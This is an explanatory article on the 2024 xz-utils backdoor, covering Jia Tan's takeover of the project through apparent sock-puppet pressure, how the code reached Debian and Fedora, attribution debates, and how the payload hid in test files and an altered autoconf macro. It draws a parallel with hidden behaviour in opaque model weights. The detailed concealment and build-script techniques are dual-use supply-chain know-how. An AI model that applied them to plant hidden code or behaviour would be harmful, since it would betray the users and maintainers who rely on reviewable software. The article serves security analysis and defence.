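# The xz-utils backdoor of 2024 and its parallel with hidden behaviour in model weights

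## Background: xz, Linux releases and model weights

The xz-utils backdoor was hidden code in two releases of XZ Utils, a free data-compression package that almost every Linux system includes. A maintainer who used the name Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024 and version 5.6.1 on 9 March. On targeted systems, the code would have let its author run any command through the SSH server, the program that accepts remote logins, without logging in. Jia Tan had been a useful contributor for more than two years, and had gained the right to publish releases after several other accounts, probably fake, pressed the project's founder to share control. On 29 March, Andres Freund reported the code to a public security mailing list in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), after finding it while investigating slow logins. By then the two versions had entered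 mostly pre-release versions of Linux. The same day, the US government's cybersecurity agency advised users to go back to an earlier version such as 5.4.6 (CISA, *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094*, 2024). According to *Half a Second* (Adrian Mastronardi, 2026), a book about the case, nobody has identified the person behind the name.

The case is relevant to AI because many developers now publish models as files that anyone can download and run. People who install such a model rely on the publisher's track record, much as Linux distributions relied on Jia Tan's, and they can read even less of what they install.

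### What xz is and who ran it

Compression rewrites a file in a shorter form from which a program can restore the original exactly. According to its README file, XZ Utils typically produces files about 30 per cent smaller than those from gzip, an older and very common tool. This saving made the .xz format popular for files that many people download, such as source code archives and the Linux kernel. The package includes xz, a command that a person types, and liblzma, which *liblzma (XZ Utils) 5.8.2*, from the small Tukaani project behind xz, defines as a general-purpose compression library. A library is code that other programs load when they need it, so liblzma can be running on a machine whose owner has never typed the xz command.

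Lasse Collin, a developer in Finland, designed the .xz format with help from others between 2005 and 2008, according to the programmer Russ Cox, whose *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the public record. Collin then maintained the project as an unpaid hobby. He built his last release before the attack, version 5.4.1, in January 2023. Jia Tan built the next one that March, and had been publishing xz releases for eleven months by the time they released 5.6.0.

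### From repository to release tarball

Open-source developers keep a project's files in a repository. The xz project uses Git, a program that stores every change, called a commit, with its date and the name its author gave. An outsider proposes a change, called a patch, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. Anyone can then read the commit line by line, as long as it consists of text.

Distributions often build software from a release tarball rather than from the repository. When a version is ready, a maintainer tags that point in the history, packs the files into a single archive, the tarball, and signs it with a cryptographic key. The tarball customarily contains files that the repository doesn't. Many C projects, including xz, use tools that generate a script to check the user's machine and prepare the compilation, and the maintainer runs those tools before packing so that others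 don't have to. A tarball therefore differs from its repository in many places, and nearly all of the differences are harmless.

Jia Tan used that gap to put an altered copy of a standard build file, build-to-host.m4, in both tarballs. Cox points out that an extra file of this kind was not suspicious in itself, since packing normally adds many. Red Hat (2024), a company that sells a commercial Linux distribution, found that the Git repository lacked the altered file but did hold the disguised code that the file activated. The signatures were valid, meaning that the holder of the signing key had approved the files and nobody had changed them since. Collin, who writes online as Larhzu, has confirmed that Jia Tan created and signed both tarballs.

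OpenSSH, which develops the most widely used SSH server, later removed the same gap from its own releases. Since version 9.8, released in July 2024, it has also stored the generated files in Git, so that the signed branch should match the signed tarball exactly (OpenSSH, 2024).

### From tarball to distribution

A distribution's packagers take the tarball, apply patches of their own, compile the result and offer it to users as a package. Debian, the volunteer distribution on which Ubuntu builds, then moves each package through several stages, which the Debian Handbook's *Lifecycle of a Release* sets out. A new version normally starts in "unstable", where developers and adventurous users run it. (Packagers can try out riskier changes in a separate area, "experimental".) Every day a program selects packages to move on to "testing". It looks for these things:

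- no critical bugs, or at least fewer than the version already in testing
- at least five days in unstable, or less if the package passes its own test suite
- successful compilation on every type of processor that Debian supports
- dependencies that testing can satisfy
- no new failures in Debian's automatic tests

The release manager copies testing after a freeze, roughly every two years, to make "stable", the version for people who care most about reliability.

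Version 5.6.0 of xz went through the first two stages quickly. By Cox's dates, it entered unstable on 26 February, two days after its release, and testing on 5 March. The criteria did little to stop it because they are meant to catch breakage. A five-day wait gives users time to report faults they notice, but the author of a backdoor tries to leave little to notice. Debian took up 5.6.1 on 27 March and withdrew it the next day, when Freund's private warning arrived. Salvatore Bonaccorso (2024) wrote in Debian's *xz-utils security update* that no stable version was known to be affected. Debian restored the older code under the number 5.6.1+really5.4.5-1 because its tools treat only a higher number as an update.

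Fedora, a community distribution with close ties to Red Hat, has similar release stages with different names. Its development version is Rawhide, and a beta precedes each numbered release. Red Hat found affected versions of xz in Rawhide and the Fedora 40 beta, but not in its commercial product, Red Hat Enterprise Linux.

### Why the SSH server loaded a compression library

Administrators use SSH to log in to remote machines. The server program, sshd, runs with full rights over the machine because it has to open sessions for any user. OpenSSH does not use liblzma directly, as Freund noted, but Linux distributions introduced a connection between the two.

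Most Linux distributions use systemd to start and supervise background programs. A program can notify systemd when it is ready, so that systemd can start whatever depends on it. OpenSSH's developers had not built this into sshd, so Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some others added it with a patch that called a function in libsystemd, a library that comes with systemd. The same library contains functions for reading systemd's log files, which may be compressed, and it depended on liblzma to decompress them. When Linux starts a program, it loads the libraries the program names, and any libraries those name in turn, into one process, where they share the same memory and rights. A patched sshd therefore loaded liblzma every time it started, though sshd never compressed anything with it, and code inside liblzma could interfere with the checks on who was logging in.

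Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS did not patch sshd in this way. Arch had packaged both bad versions, and its notice *The xz package has been backdoored* began as an urgent call to upgrade. Arch later added that, as far as it knew, the malicious code had never entered its binaries, because the build script inserted it only when it detected a Debian or Fedora packaging environment. Gentoo's *XZ utils* (2024) gives the same two reasons for thinking its users were safe: Gentoo did not meet the script's conditions, and its sshd had no systemd patch. A machine could therefore have version 5.6.0 installed without having a working backdoor.

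People who knew the software disagreed about whether sshd had needed libsystemd. Lennart Poettering, systemd's founder, thought it had not. In a comment of 29 March, quoted on the Openwall (2024) mailing list, he wrote that the ready message is a single piece of text sent to a local socket, and that he tells programmers to implement it themselves if they want nothing else from the library. Colin Watson, who maintains Debian's OpenSSH package, was less sure. In *A backdoor in xz* (cjwatson, 2024), he called the idea tempting but the amount of code "pretty horrible", and he saw no hope that OpenSSH's own developers would accept such a patch. But OpenSSH 9.8 can notify systemd with its own code, without libsystemd. Ubuntu also removed libsystemd from its sshd, and Trevisan and Rosbrook, in *openssh (1:9.6p1-3ubuntu13)*, cite the xz backdoor as the reason.

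Poettering added that even without that link, liblzma can end up in sshd by another route, through libselinux, a security library that far more programs load. On 5 March, more than three weeks before the disclosure, libsystemd's developers had merged a change that removed its dependency on liblzma, but distributions were not yet shipping it.

### Backdoors and the people who plant them

A backdoor is a deliberately hidden function that gives its author access or control. An ordinary security bug can have much the same effects, but it is unintentional. OpenSSH 9.8, for instance, fixed an accidental timing error that let an attacker run code with full privileges after an average of six to eight hours of constant connections in laboratory conditions.

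The input or condition that activates a backdoor is its trigger. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in open-source projects, gives a simple example from vsFTPd, a file-transfer server. In a tampered copy of the official release, a username containing ":)" opened a remote session with full rights. Anyone who knew this could use the backdoor. The xz backdoor had a keyed trigger, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, so even someone who found and understood the backdoor could not open it.

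Jia Tan hid the backdoor's code in two of xz's test files, and the altered build script fetched it from there. The files were opaque, meaning that a reviewer could neither read them nor regenerate them from something readable. A compression project has good reasons to keep many such files, because it must test its decoder on damaged and unusual archives. Long before Jia Tan appeared, the README for xz's test files had explained that many were made by hand and that "there is no better 'source code' than the files themselves". Reviewers also had little reason to worry about test files because, as *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) observes, developers expect compilation to touch only source code and expect test files to matter only when the tests run.

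The accounts that pressed Collin to hand over control appear to have been sock puppets, false identities that make one party look like several people. Cox, following the journalist Brian Krebs, notes that many of the accounts' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data.

An attacker can gain a maintainer's powers by stealing an account or by being appointed a maintainer, and the two call for different defences. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023) lists several methods, including deceiving the existing maintainers, reusing stolen passwords and breaking into a maintainer's computer. It also covers previously honest maintainers who sabotage their own packages in protest. The paper ranks account theft, which happened to the JavaScript tool eslint, as the second most common attack, after uploading packages with names that resemble popular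 ones. The rightful owner of a stolen account may notice a release they did not make and can lock the thief out, and stronger login checks make the theft harder. These defences don't work against a hostile maintainer, who logs in with their own password and signs with their own key.

Freund reasoned in his report that, given weeks of activity around the malicious files, the committer was either involved or the victim of a severe break-in. He thought a break-in less likely, because the same person had been discussing "fixes" for the backdoor's side effects on several mailing lists. The history that Cox assembled afterwards, which includes apparently fake supporters as far back as 2022, makes the case for a hostile maintainer much stronger. The division of access limited the damage. According to Larhzu, Jia Tan could reach only what the project hosted on GitHub, while Collin alone controlled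 the main website and the original repositories.

### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers inside a neural network, the type of program behind today's chatbots. The program's code is fairly short. It turns the input into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights through many layers, and turns the result into an output, such as the next fragment of a sentence. The output depends almost entirely on the weights, which nobody writes by hand. Training starts from random values, runs the network on examples from a huge collection of text, measures the error *L* in its output, and moves each weight *w* a small step in the direction that reduces the error (*w* becomes *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the step size). After many rounds, the publisher saves the weights to files and, for an open-weight model, uploads them to a site such as Hugging Face, usually without the training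 data. The files contain billions of numbers with no names or comments. Compiled software is also hard to read, but a specialist can translate it back into instructions that each have a definite meaning. Reading a network's multiplications does not reveal their purpose, because each behaviour draws on a vast number of weights and each weight plays a part in many behaviours. Researchers can recover some of what particular groups of weights do, but this is still far from reviewing a model as one reviews a commit. Users cannot regenerate the files to check them either, because they lack the data and, for large models, the money. Weights files are therefore opaque, as the test archives in xz were, but they are the product itself rather than material for testing it.

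## Mailing lists and commit logs: how Jia Tan became a maintainer

Jia Tan has never explained the attack in public. Lasse Collin, known online as Larhzu, keeps a short page of facts about it and was still writing an article in August 2026 on how the backdoor got into the releases. Outsiders have therefore worked mainly from the archive of the xz-devel mailing list, the commits in the project's Git repository and, from December 2022, the activity on its GitHub pages. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* puts the main events in order, and later researchers have counted and compared them.

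### Patches and complaints, October 2021 to June 2022

Jia Tan's first patch reached the list on 29 October 2021. It added an .editorconfig file, which tells text editors how to indent a project's code and doesn't affect the program itself. A second patch, a month later, addressed an apparent problem with reproducible builds, which give identical output whenever someone compiles the same source. Cox considers these patches and the ones that followed innocent even in retrospect. On 7 February 2022 Collin merged the first commit with one of Jia Tan's email addresses. It made liblzma check for missing settings before using them.

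On 19 April Jia Tan sent another patch. Three days later someone called Jigar Kumar complained that it had not been merged: "Patches spend years on this mailing list." Collin had merged four of Jia Tan's patches by then. On 19 May another newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained XZ for Java, a sister project that Collin also ran. Collin apologised for his slowness the same day. He wrote that his resources were too limited, that something had to change in the long term, and that Jia Tan, who had been helping him off-list, "might have a bigger role in the future".

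The messages then became ruder. On 27 May Kumar complained that after a month the April patch was no closer to being accepted. On 7 June, in the thread about Java, Kumar told Ens that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer, because the current one "lost interest or doesn't care to maintain anymore". Collin replied the next day that he had not lost interest but that "my ability to care has been fairly limited", mostly because of long-term mental health problems. He also reminded the list that xz was "an unpaid hobby project", and mentioned again that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

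Both accounts kept pressing Collin. On 14 June Kumar wrote, "Right now you choke your repo," and asked why Collin would wait until version 5.4.0 to change maintainer. A week later Ens expressed sympathy about Collin's health, told him that "the community desires more", and suggested that he give up either the C version or the Java version. On 22 June Kumar asked Jia Tan on the list, "Why can't you commit this yourself?" Collin replied on 29 June that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change in maintainership was under way. Neither Kumar nor Ens posted to xz-devel again.

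The pressure campaign may have hurried a handover that Collin was already considering because he was tired and someone competent had turned up to help. This is a slightly weaker claim than Cox's conclusion that the campaign worked, but it fits the dates better. Collin first raised the idea of a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, when the list had received one complaint from Kumar and a civil question from Ens, and by then he and Jia Tan were already working together privately. Their private messages might settle the matter, but Collin has not published them.

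Kumar and Ens may have been sock puppets. Their addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, and their email provider offers another clue. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* examined the accounts that used Proton Mail, which gives each address an encryption key with a creation date, and found that the keys dated from the day of the account's first post or a few days before. A user can replace a key, though, so an address may be older than its key. Their disappearance is weaker evidence than it seems, because people often join a project's list to raise one matter and then leave. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025), a software-engineering study of the attack, counted eight new names on the mailing list in the period of these complaints, on top of 29 earlier ones, and six of the new ones were active only in that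 period. Kumar and Ens stand out because both demanded the same change and one person benefited from it.

### Control of the project's surroundings

Over the next few months Jia Tan began to answer questions on the list with the authority of a maintainer, and in September 2022 summarised the plans for version 5.4.0. On 28 October Jia Tan joined Tukaani's organisation on GitHub. Membership gives no special access, but it is required before access can be granted. The first proof of commit access is a batch of changes that Jia Tan merged directly into the repository on 30 December, though Collin may have granted the access earlier.

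The right to change code was one of several powers that passed to Jia Tan, wholly or partly, by Cox's dates:

| Part of the project | What changed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Bug reports | An alias that reached both maintainers replaced Collin's personal address | 30 November 2022 |
| Code | Jia Tan merged commits without Collin | 30 December 2022 |
| Releases | Jia Tan built and tagged a version, 5.4.2, for the first time | 18 March 2023 |
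| Fuzzing reports | Google's OSS-Fuzz began to send its findings to Jia Tan | 20 March 2023 |
| Website | The xz home page moved to GitHub, under Jia Tan's control | 19 January 2024 |
| Linux kernel | Collin proposed Jia Tan as joint maintainer of the kernel's xz code | 20 March 2024 |

OSS-Fuzz is a free service that feeds malformed input to open-source programs and reports the crashes. With the new contact address, Jia Tan would be among the first to learn if the service found something odd, or if an outsider reported a bug by following the project's instructions. When Freund found the backdoor, he did not report it upstream, because someone upstream appeared to be involved.

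Przymus and Durieux add that Jia Tan created the project's GitHub repository, and so owned it, and set up a bug report form that gave Jia Tan's address instead of Collin's. The website was moved after a GitHub user requested it. Of the 24 people who took part in the project during that phase, Przymus and Durieux single out only this user as lacking a credible history.

Most of these changes looked like help, because Collin had too much to do and many developers expect to find projects on GitHub. Collin still controlled the main website, so after the disclosure he could move the home page back by deleting a single address record. The kernel proposal shows how far the trust had spread by the end. Cox sees no sign of bad faith in it on Collin's part, but it would have given Jia Tan an accepted way to send changes to the kernel.

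### Hans Jansen, Landlock and the push for adoption

On 22 June 2023 a third newcomer, Hans Jansen, sent two patches that made liblzma choose the fastest version of a checksum routine for the user's processor at start-up. They used GNU indirect functions, or ifunc. Collin reworked the final commit and Jia Tan merged it. The gain in speed was small, but the backdoor later needed ifunc to reach other programs' functions while they could still be changed. Two weeks after the merge, Jia Tan switched ifunc off in the builds that OSS-Fuzz tested, saying it clashed with a tool for catching memory errors. Cox acknowledges that this step, and even Jansen's patches, could have been innocent in isolation.

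Przymus and Durieux also leave the question of Jansen's patches open. They note that the work took specific expertise and came from a recently created GitHub account with little other activity. The stronger evidence came nine months later, when Jansen reappeared to ask Debian to adopt the backdoored version 5.6.1. The two patches alone could have come from an independent engineer interested in checksum speed, but it is harder to see why that person would come back just to promote this release.

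By late February 2024 the malicious test files were in the repository and version 5.6.0 was out. A change made in the same week disabled xz's use of Landlock, a security feature of the Linux kernel that lets a program give up rights it doesn't need, so that someone who hijacks the program can do less. When a user builds xz, the build tools try to compile a tiny program that uses Landlock, and turn the feature on if this works. The change put a typo in the tiny program so that it could never compile, and the build tools always left Landlock off, as if the system didn't support it.

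Cox dates this change to 28 February, while Przymus and Durieux give 26 February. The difference may arise because Git records separately when a change was written and when it was committed. Cox says the purpose of the change is unclear, but he suspects it was preparation for something other than the attack on sshd, because that attack ran through liblzma and Landlock protects only the xz command. Git lists Collin as the committer. Cox thinks it more likely that Collin missed the typo than that Jia Tan forged his name, since Jia Tan did not forge the committer on many other changes.

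Getting the new versions into distributions also took persuasion. On 27 February Jia Tan began writing to Richard W.M. Jones, a Red Hat employee, to have xz updated in Fedora 40. Jones has confirmed this privately to Cox. Jansen asked Debian to update xz on 25 March, and other addresses that appear nowhere else online, each made of a name and some digits, supported the request. The Intercept reports that Ens also returned after two years of silence to press for faster updates. On 28 March, the day Freund sent his private warning, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to take 5.6.1 from Debian.

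Between those requests Jia Tan had to fix a fault in the backdoor. On 4 March errors from Valgrind, a program that checks how other programs use memory, began to appear in Red Hat's distributions. On 8 March Jia Tan committed a purported fix, which Cox calls an effective misdirection. The real fix came a day later, in new versions of the two test files. Jia Tan wrote in the commit message that the original files had come from random data generated locally, and that a fixed seed would make the new ones easier to reproduce. A reader with no reason to be suspicious would probably have approved of the change.

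The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that Jia Tan hurried because a developer proposed on 29 February to cut the link between libsystemd and liblzma, which would have defeated the attack. The proposal came five days after the release of 5.6.0, so it can only explain what happened afterwards. However, developers had mentioned the idea twice in late January, and someone watching closely could have acted on that. Przymus and Durieux offer another reason, that Jia Tan timed the attack for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4, due at the end of April, and for the next Debian release. Jia Tan's emails to Jones, which concern Fedora 40, are more direct evidence of the reason for the hurry.

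### What researchers counted

*Wolves in the Repository* is the fullest attempt to describe this activity in numbers. Przymus and Durieux collected 1,020 commits, 307 mailing-list messages and, from a public archive, 2,944 GitHub events such as opening an issue, commenting on one or pushing code. A program labelled each of 91,263 changed lines as code, documentation, tests or translation. The researchers then read the emails, reviews and discussions and sorted them into categories they developed along the way, because no existing scheme fit an attack like this one. They also checked 62 email addresses against Have I Been Pwned, a database of leaked accounts.

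The study found eight malicious commits, all from 2024. Collin gave the same count when he considered removing the malicious files from the project's history. He decided to leave them in because they are harmless without the trigger code, which only the tarballs contained. Jia Tan does not seem to have tampered with the history either. The study found no sign of a forced push, which can overwrite a repository's history, and Collin detected none on the main branches after the project's official home moved to GitHub.

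In 2022, Jia Tan mostly contributed code. In 2023, the work shifted to upkeep, such as translations, the build system, automatic tests and answering users, and Jia Tan became more active than Collin in dealing with the public. Coding picked up again in early 2024. Over the whole period, though, Jia Tan changed more lines of documentation and translation than of program code, probably with the help of automatic tools. The translations covered so many languages that the researchers doubt Jia Tan knew them all. Jia Tan also replaced the project's existing translation process, although Collin opposed the change.

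A corrected manual page attracts little scrutiny but still adds to a contributor's record, which is useful to an attacker. Many honest newcomers do the same kind of work because it is the easiest way into a project. Przymus and Durieux judge Jia Tan's reviews of other people's code reasonable, even on fairly complicated changes. With hindsight, they find the rapid change in apparent expertise and the unusual amount of time spent suspicious, but they concede that keen and skilled volunteers often show both. They also count an early attempt to replace the project's test framework with Jia Tan's own among the suspicious acts, though plenty of enthusiastic programmers propose similar changes.

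Some of the study's dates are inconsistent or differ from Cox's. It gives the campaign's length as 2.6 years, but its own start and end dates, 29 October 2021 and 28 March 2024, are 2.4 years apart. It dates Jia Tan's first release to 13 December 2022, three months earlier than Cox does. That date fits version 5.4.0, which Jia Tan had said was due that month. It also dates the first backdoor commit to 22 January 2024, where Cox has 23 February. These differences don't change the overall story, but they put the two accounts a month apart on how long the malicious files were in the repository.

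Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, looked for ways Jia Tan differed from a legitimate maintainer. They compared Jia Tan with Collin from January 2022 to June 2024, counting each file in each commit as one change. Jia Tan made 697 changes, averaging 132 lines added or removed, and Collin made 1,973, averaging 47. The largest changes came around the time of the backdoor.

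The comparison is weaker than the averages suggest. The size of Jia Tan's changes had a standard deviation of 492 lines, so a few very large ones could account for most of the gap. Jia Tan also handled many translation files, which are long. The period includes three months after the disclosure, when Collin was reviewing all of Jia Tan's work and reverting parts of it. To know whether Jia Tan's genuine contributions looked odd, one would need to compare them with those of other recent volunteers in similar projects, rather than with those of Collin, who had written most of the program.

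### Who was behind the accounts

Freund doubted that anyone had broken into Jia Tan's account, because of the public talk of "fixes". The later record makes theft even less plausible, since a thief would have had to control the account, the signing key and the mailbox long enough to write to Jones, file a request with Ubuntu and repair the backdoor without the real owner raising an alarm. Jia Tan didn't respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

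The names and addresses have not revealed who Jia Tan was. The GitHub account was called JiaT75, the email address on most commits contained a second handle, and only one commit gave the name as Jia Cheong Tan. Cox thinks another stray address, used once in June 2022, may have been a slip in Jia Tan's settings. These details suggest somebody of East Asian origin, but whoever ran the account could have invented them all.

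Investigators therefore examined the timestamps on Jia Tan's commits. Git records the time of each commit along with the time zone set on the author's computer. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted 676 commits marked eight hours ahead of UTC, the time zone of China and the Philippines, ten marked three hours ahead and four marked two hours ahead. He suspected that the 14 exceptions dated from trips to an intelligence agency. According to The Economist's *A stealth attack came close to compromising the world's computers*, Rhea Karty and Simon Henniger had already argued that Jia Tan had tried to disguise a time zone two or three hours ahead of UTC. Finland, Israel and western Russia are all in those time zones.

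Joey Hess, a former Debian developer, pointed out on the same mailing list that Collin had committed many of the stray commits, which would leave Collin's Finnish time zone on them. Colomar accepted this explanation for most of them, but not for four commits dated from 29 February to 5 March 2024, between the two backdoored releases, where Jia Tan was the committer and the time zone was still +0200. Two days later Colomar withdrew these too, because Jia Tan had copied commits of Collin's to another branch with an option that reuses the original date and time zone. In one case, the original and the copy have the same author time, 23:21:26 on 5 March. Colomar called the strays "a red herring" and concluded that everything Jia Tan did was consistently marked +0800.

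That leaves the hours of work. Bachmeyer (2024), replying in the same thread, ignored the zone labels and used only the counts of seconds, which he considered harder to fake convincingly. About 85 per cent of Jia Tan's commits fell between 12:00 and 17:00 UTC, or 91 per cent without the hectic months of 2024. How this looks depends on where one supposes Jia Tan to have been:

| Supposed location | Offset from UTC | Local time of the busy period |
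|---|---|---|
| China, Taiwan, Philippines | +8 | 20:00 to 01:00 |
| Western Russia, or Finland and Israel in summer | +3 | 15:00 to 20:00 |
| Eastern South America | −3 | 09:00 to 14:00 |
| Eastern United States in summer | −4 | 08:00 to 13:00 |

Bachmeyer thought the pattern suggested office workers, because the activity ended almost as sharply as it began. He imagined a bureaucracy with morning planning meetings and a fixed time to go home, but he could not find a likely location for the office. UTC−3 fits the start of a working day but covers few plausible places. He also argued against Israel, because Jia Tan worked on Friday nights and Saturdays and mostly rested on Sundays. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) also rejected the theory of UTC+2 or UTC+3, and noted that noon UTC is eight in the morning in the eastern United States.

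The commit times may not reflect office hours. If the time zone on the commits is real, Jia Tan worked from eight in the evening until one in the morning, like a volunteer with a day job or someone posing as one. Jia Tan may also have shifted towards the Finnish afternoon and evening to work with Collin. Bachmeyer called the pattern a weak indicator and was not yet sure that his analysis was correct. Comparing summer and winter commits might narrow down the location, because Finland, Israel and the United States change their clocks and China does not, but his totals do not separate the seasons.

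The moderator of the mailing list, who goes by Solar Designer, reluctantly let this discussion through. He warned that time zones are easy to fake and doubted that naming a country would help anyone detect the next attack. Bachmeyer thought a firm attribution could cause a scandal and deter others.

Many commentators still suspected a government. In *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls it a "major nation-state attack". The pseudonymous researcher known as The Grugq told The Economist that he suspected the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The SVR had got into American government networks in 2019 and 2020 by tampering with SolarWinds' network-management software. The argument for a state is that the operation was patient, running for more than two years with no payment in sight, and that it used several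 false identities and skilfully hidden code. The keyed trigger also fits, since spies want a way in that their rivals cannot use, though a criminal who planned to sell access would want the same thing.

None of this identifies a particular actor, and Schneier acknowledges in the same essay that nobody knows who targeted Collin. Molly, a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation who uses a single name, told The Intercept that the care taken was abnormal but that nothing yet showed whether a state, a hacking group or a rogue developer was responsible. The false identities Kumar, Ens and Jansen had almost no online past. The Intercept compares them with a leaked document from HBGary Federal, a defence contractor, which describes building an elaborate online past for each invented person.

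The amount of work also leaves open whether Jia Tan was one person or a team. Colomar counted 690 commits over about 25 months, or fewer than 28 a month, and some were counted twice because they exist on two branches. One skilled person could have done that in their spare time, particularly since so much of it was translations and manuals. The compiled backdoor required much more expertise, but not necessarily a large team.

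No attribution was accepted in 2025 or 2026. The two studies from 2025 name nobody, and Mastronardi, in a book last updated in July 2026, argues that the operator may never be identified. At least one person has reportedly claimed responsibility. The Nightly, an Australian news site, reported that a Chinese citizen had boasted of the attack in a chat, and said it had evidence that the person was the son of a senior Chinese official. Anyone could make such a boast, and the family connection does not confirm it. The real author could prove responsibility by signing a message with the secret key that the backdoor was built to recognise, but nobody appears to have done so.

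### How many people, and since when

Several observers believe that more than one person used the name Jia Tan. Welsh and colleagues tested this on the GitHub issues that Jia Tan wrote. They measured features such as sentence length, punctuation, range of vocabulary and emotional tone, then used a standard algorithm to group the issues by similarity. The issues split most cleanly into two groups. One, mostly positive in tone, was common in early 2023 and came back around the time of the backdoor. The other dominated from the middle of 2023 and included most of the negative messages.

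The paper treats this as a possible sign of two authors. But the algorithm will divide any collection of texts into as many groups as the user requests, and a single person writes differently when welcoming a contributor and when arguing about a bug. Running it on Collin's issues, which everyone agrees one man wrote, would give some idea of how often it splits one person's writing. The commits at unusual hours are also weak evidence because, as Welsh and colleagues acknowledge, Jia Tan had sometimes submitted harmless code at such times too. Przymus and Durieux found similar patterns of activity among the suspicious accounts but no direct link between them. Kumar, Ens, Jansen and Jia Tan could therefore be one operator or a team, or some of them could be real people whose wishes happened to suit the attacker.

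The logs also don't always show who did what. On 5 April 2024, while the project's repositories were disabled, GitHub closed all its open pull requests (proposals to merge a change) and wrongly recorded Collin as having closed them. Three days earlier, GitHub had restored Collin's account, which it had suspended along with Jia Tan's. Researchers who use GitHub's event data have to trust thousands of similar entries, most of which nobody has reason to dispute. Private emails and much of the project's live chat, where the two maintainers developed their working relationship, are missing altogether.

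It is also uncertain when Jia Tan decided on a backdoor. Evan Boehs's *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor* (2024) points to a 2021 contribution to libarchive, a library for reading archive files. The change was described as adding text to a warning, but it also replaced a function that prints text safely with an unsafe one, and the project merged it. If that was deliberate, Jia Tan was already looking for ways to weaken widely used software before sending anything to xz, but programmers also make this mistake by accident.

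If Jia Tan controlled the Kumar and Ens accounts that complained in 2022, somebody was trying to get control of xz by deceit as early as April of that year, though they may not yet have chosen sshd as the target. Without that link, Jia Tan might have been an honest volunteer who sold out, came under pressure or changed their mind at some point in 2023. Jia Tan's first act in xz itself that has no innocent explanation is the early 2024 commit that hid the backdoor in the test files.

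## Reading the build scripts: how code was hidden in test files

On 23 February 2024, the day before version 5.6.0 came out, Jia Tan added five files to xz's test collection. Bachmeyer (2024), who traced the commits for a GNU mailing list, later extracted the backdoor from two of them. The first, bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz, contained a short script. The second, good-large_compressed.lzma, contained a longer script and a compiled object, which is machine code that a build can link into a program. During compilation, the altered build macro in the release tarballs found the first file and ran its script.

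Freund outlined this in his report. The next day the security researcher Gynvael Coldwind published a stage-by-stage account of how the scripts were disguised, and on 2 April Cox followed with *The xz attack shell script* (2024), which goes through them almost line by line.

### Why test files were a good hiding place

A decompressor has to handle damaged input, because downloads get cut off and attackers send malformed files. The project's README, *xz and .lzma Test Files*, divides its samples into good files, which must decode, unsupported files, which use features that the format doesn't yet define, and bad files, which must make the decoder report an error. One bad file lacks its last byte. Another differs from a good file by a single byte in its checksum. A third declares sizes that add up to exactly 2^64 bytes, which is more than the format allows. It is included because older versions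 of liblzma failed to detect that error in one place. Ordinary compression software doesn't produce files like these, so developers made many of them by editing raw bytes. The README's remark that the files have no better source than themselves was therefore fair. The same remark appears in an early version, *lzma Test Files*, which describes only .lzma files.

Compressed and encrypted data both look random, so someone who opened one of Jia Tan's test files in an editor would have seen the same kind of noise as in the files around it.

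The README accurately described bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz as a file with three streams, or self-contained compressed pieces, of which the first and third were valid and the second was corrupt. It did not mention that a simple swap of characters would repair the second stream, or that the repaired stream was a program.

Freund wrote that no test in 5.6.0 used the new files. But Collin noted in his commit-by-commit review, published through Tukaani, that the project's test script picks up every file in the directory, so each new file got a decompression test automatically. Both accounts can be right, since nobody had written a test specifically for these files until 8 March. The automatic test did not put the attack at risk, because the good file decoded and the bad file failed, as the test expected.

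Collin's review also lists a January 2024 commit as the first to prepare for the backdoor, and describes it as closely resembling existing code for ARM64 processors. That commit may be why Przymus and Durieux date the first backdoor commit a month earlier than Cox does.

Reviewers could work through readable code and argue about it, but the test files gave them nothing comparable to work through. Bachmeyer also called a commit of 12 February "very suspicious" because it prepared for the removal of some bounds checks, which stop a program from reading past the end of its input. Collin reviewed the commit and cleared it. He had asked for the change himself, and the new code checks once per loop that enough input remains. The loop can run up to 48 steps that may each read a byte, but Collin explains that about 20 bytes are enough because the steps can't all need a new byte.

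### The altered macro

GNU autoconf and its companion tools generate xz's build script, configure, by combining the project's own settings with macros, which are short named templates that expand into longer pieces of shell script. The configure script writes a Makefile, and the program make follows it to compile the code.

The file build-to-host.m4 is a genuine GNU macro. Bachmeyer found that it does not appear in xz's own settings because it comes in with gettext, the GNU system for translating a program's messages. Gettext began using it in February 2023. Bachmeyer considers that change innocent but suspects the attacker was waiting for such an opportunity, since it gave a file of this name a good reason to be in the tarball.

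Jia Tan raised the number at the top of the file from 3 to 30, updated the copyright years and added lines that resembled the existing ones. Cox calls the changes fairly plausible. Guillem Jover (2024), a Debian developer who considers himself fluent in this kind of code, wrote to Debian's development list that on a quick review the file "would look very non-suspicious to me".

The new number mattered because distributions don't simply trust the build scripts in a tarball. Debian regenerated them when it built the backdoored packages, as Adrian (2024) pointed out on the same list. This should have been a chance to lose the altered macro, but the tools compare serial numbers and keep the higher one, and two comparisons went the attacker's way:

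- Jia Tan had prepared the tarball with gettext 0.22.4, whose main macro depends on build-to-host. Debian had gettext 0.21, whose main macro doesn't. The newer macro had the higher serial number, 77 against 71, so Debian's tools kept it and the dependency with it.
- If Debian had upgraded gettext, it would have had a clean build-to-host with serial number 3, and its tools would have kept the altered copy with serial number 30.

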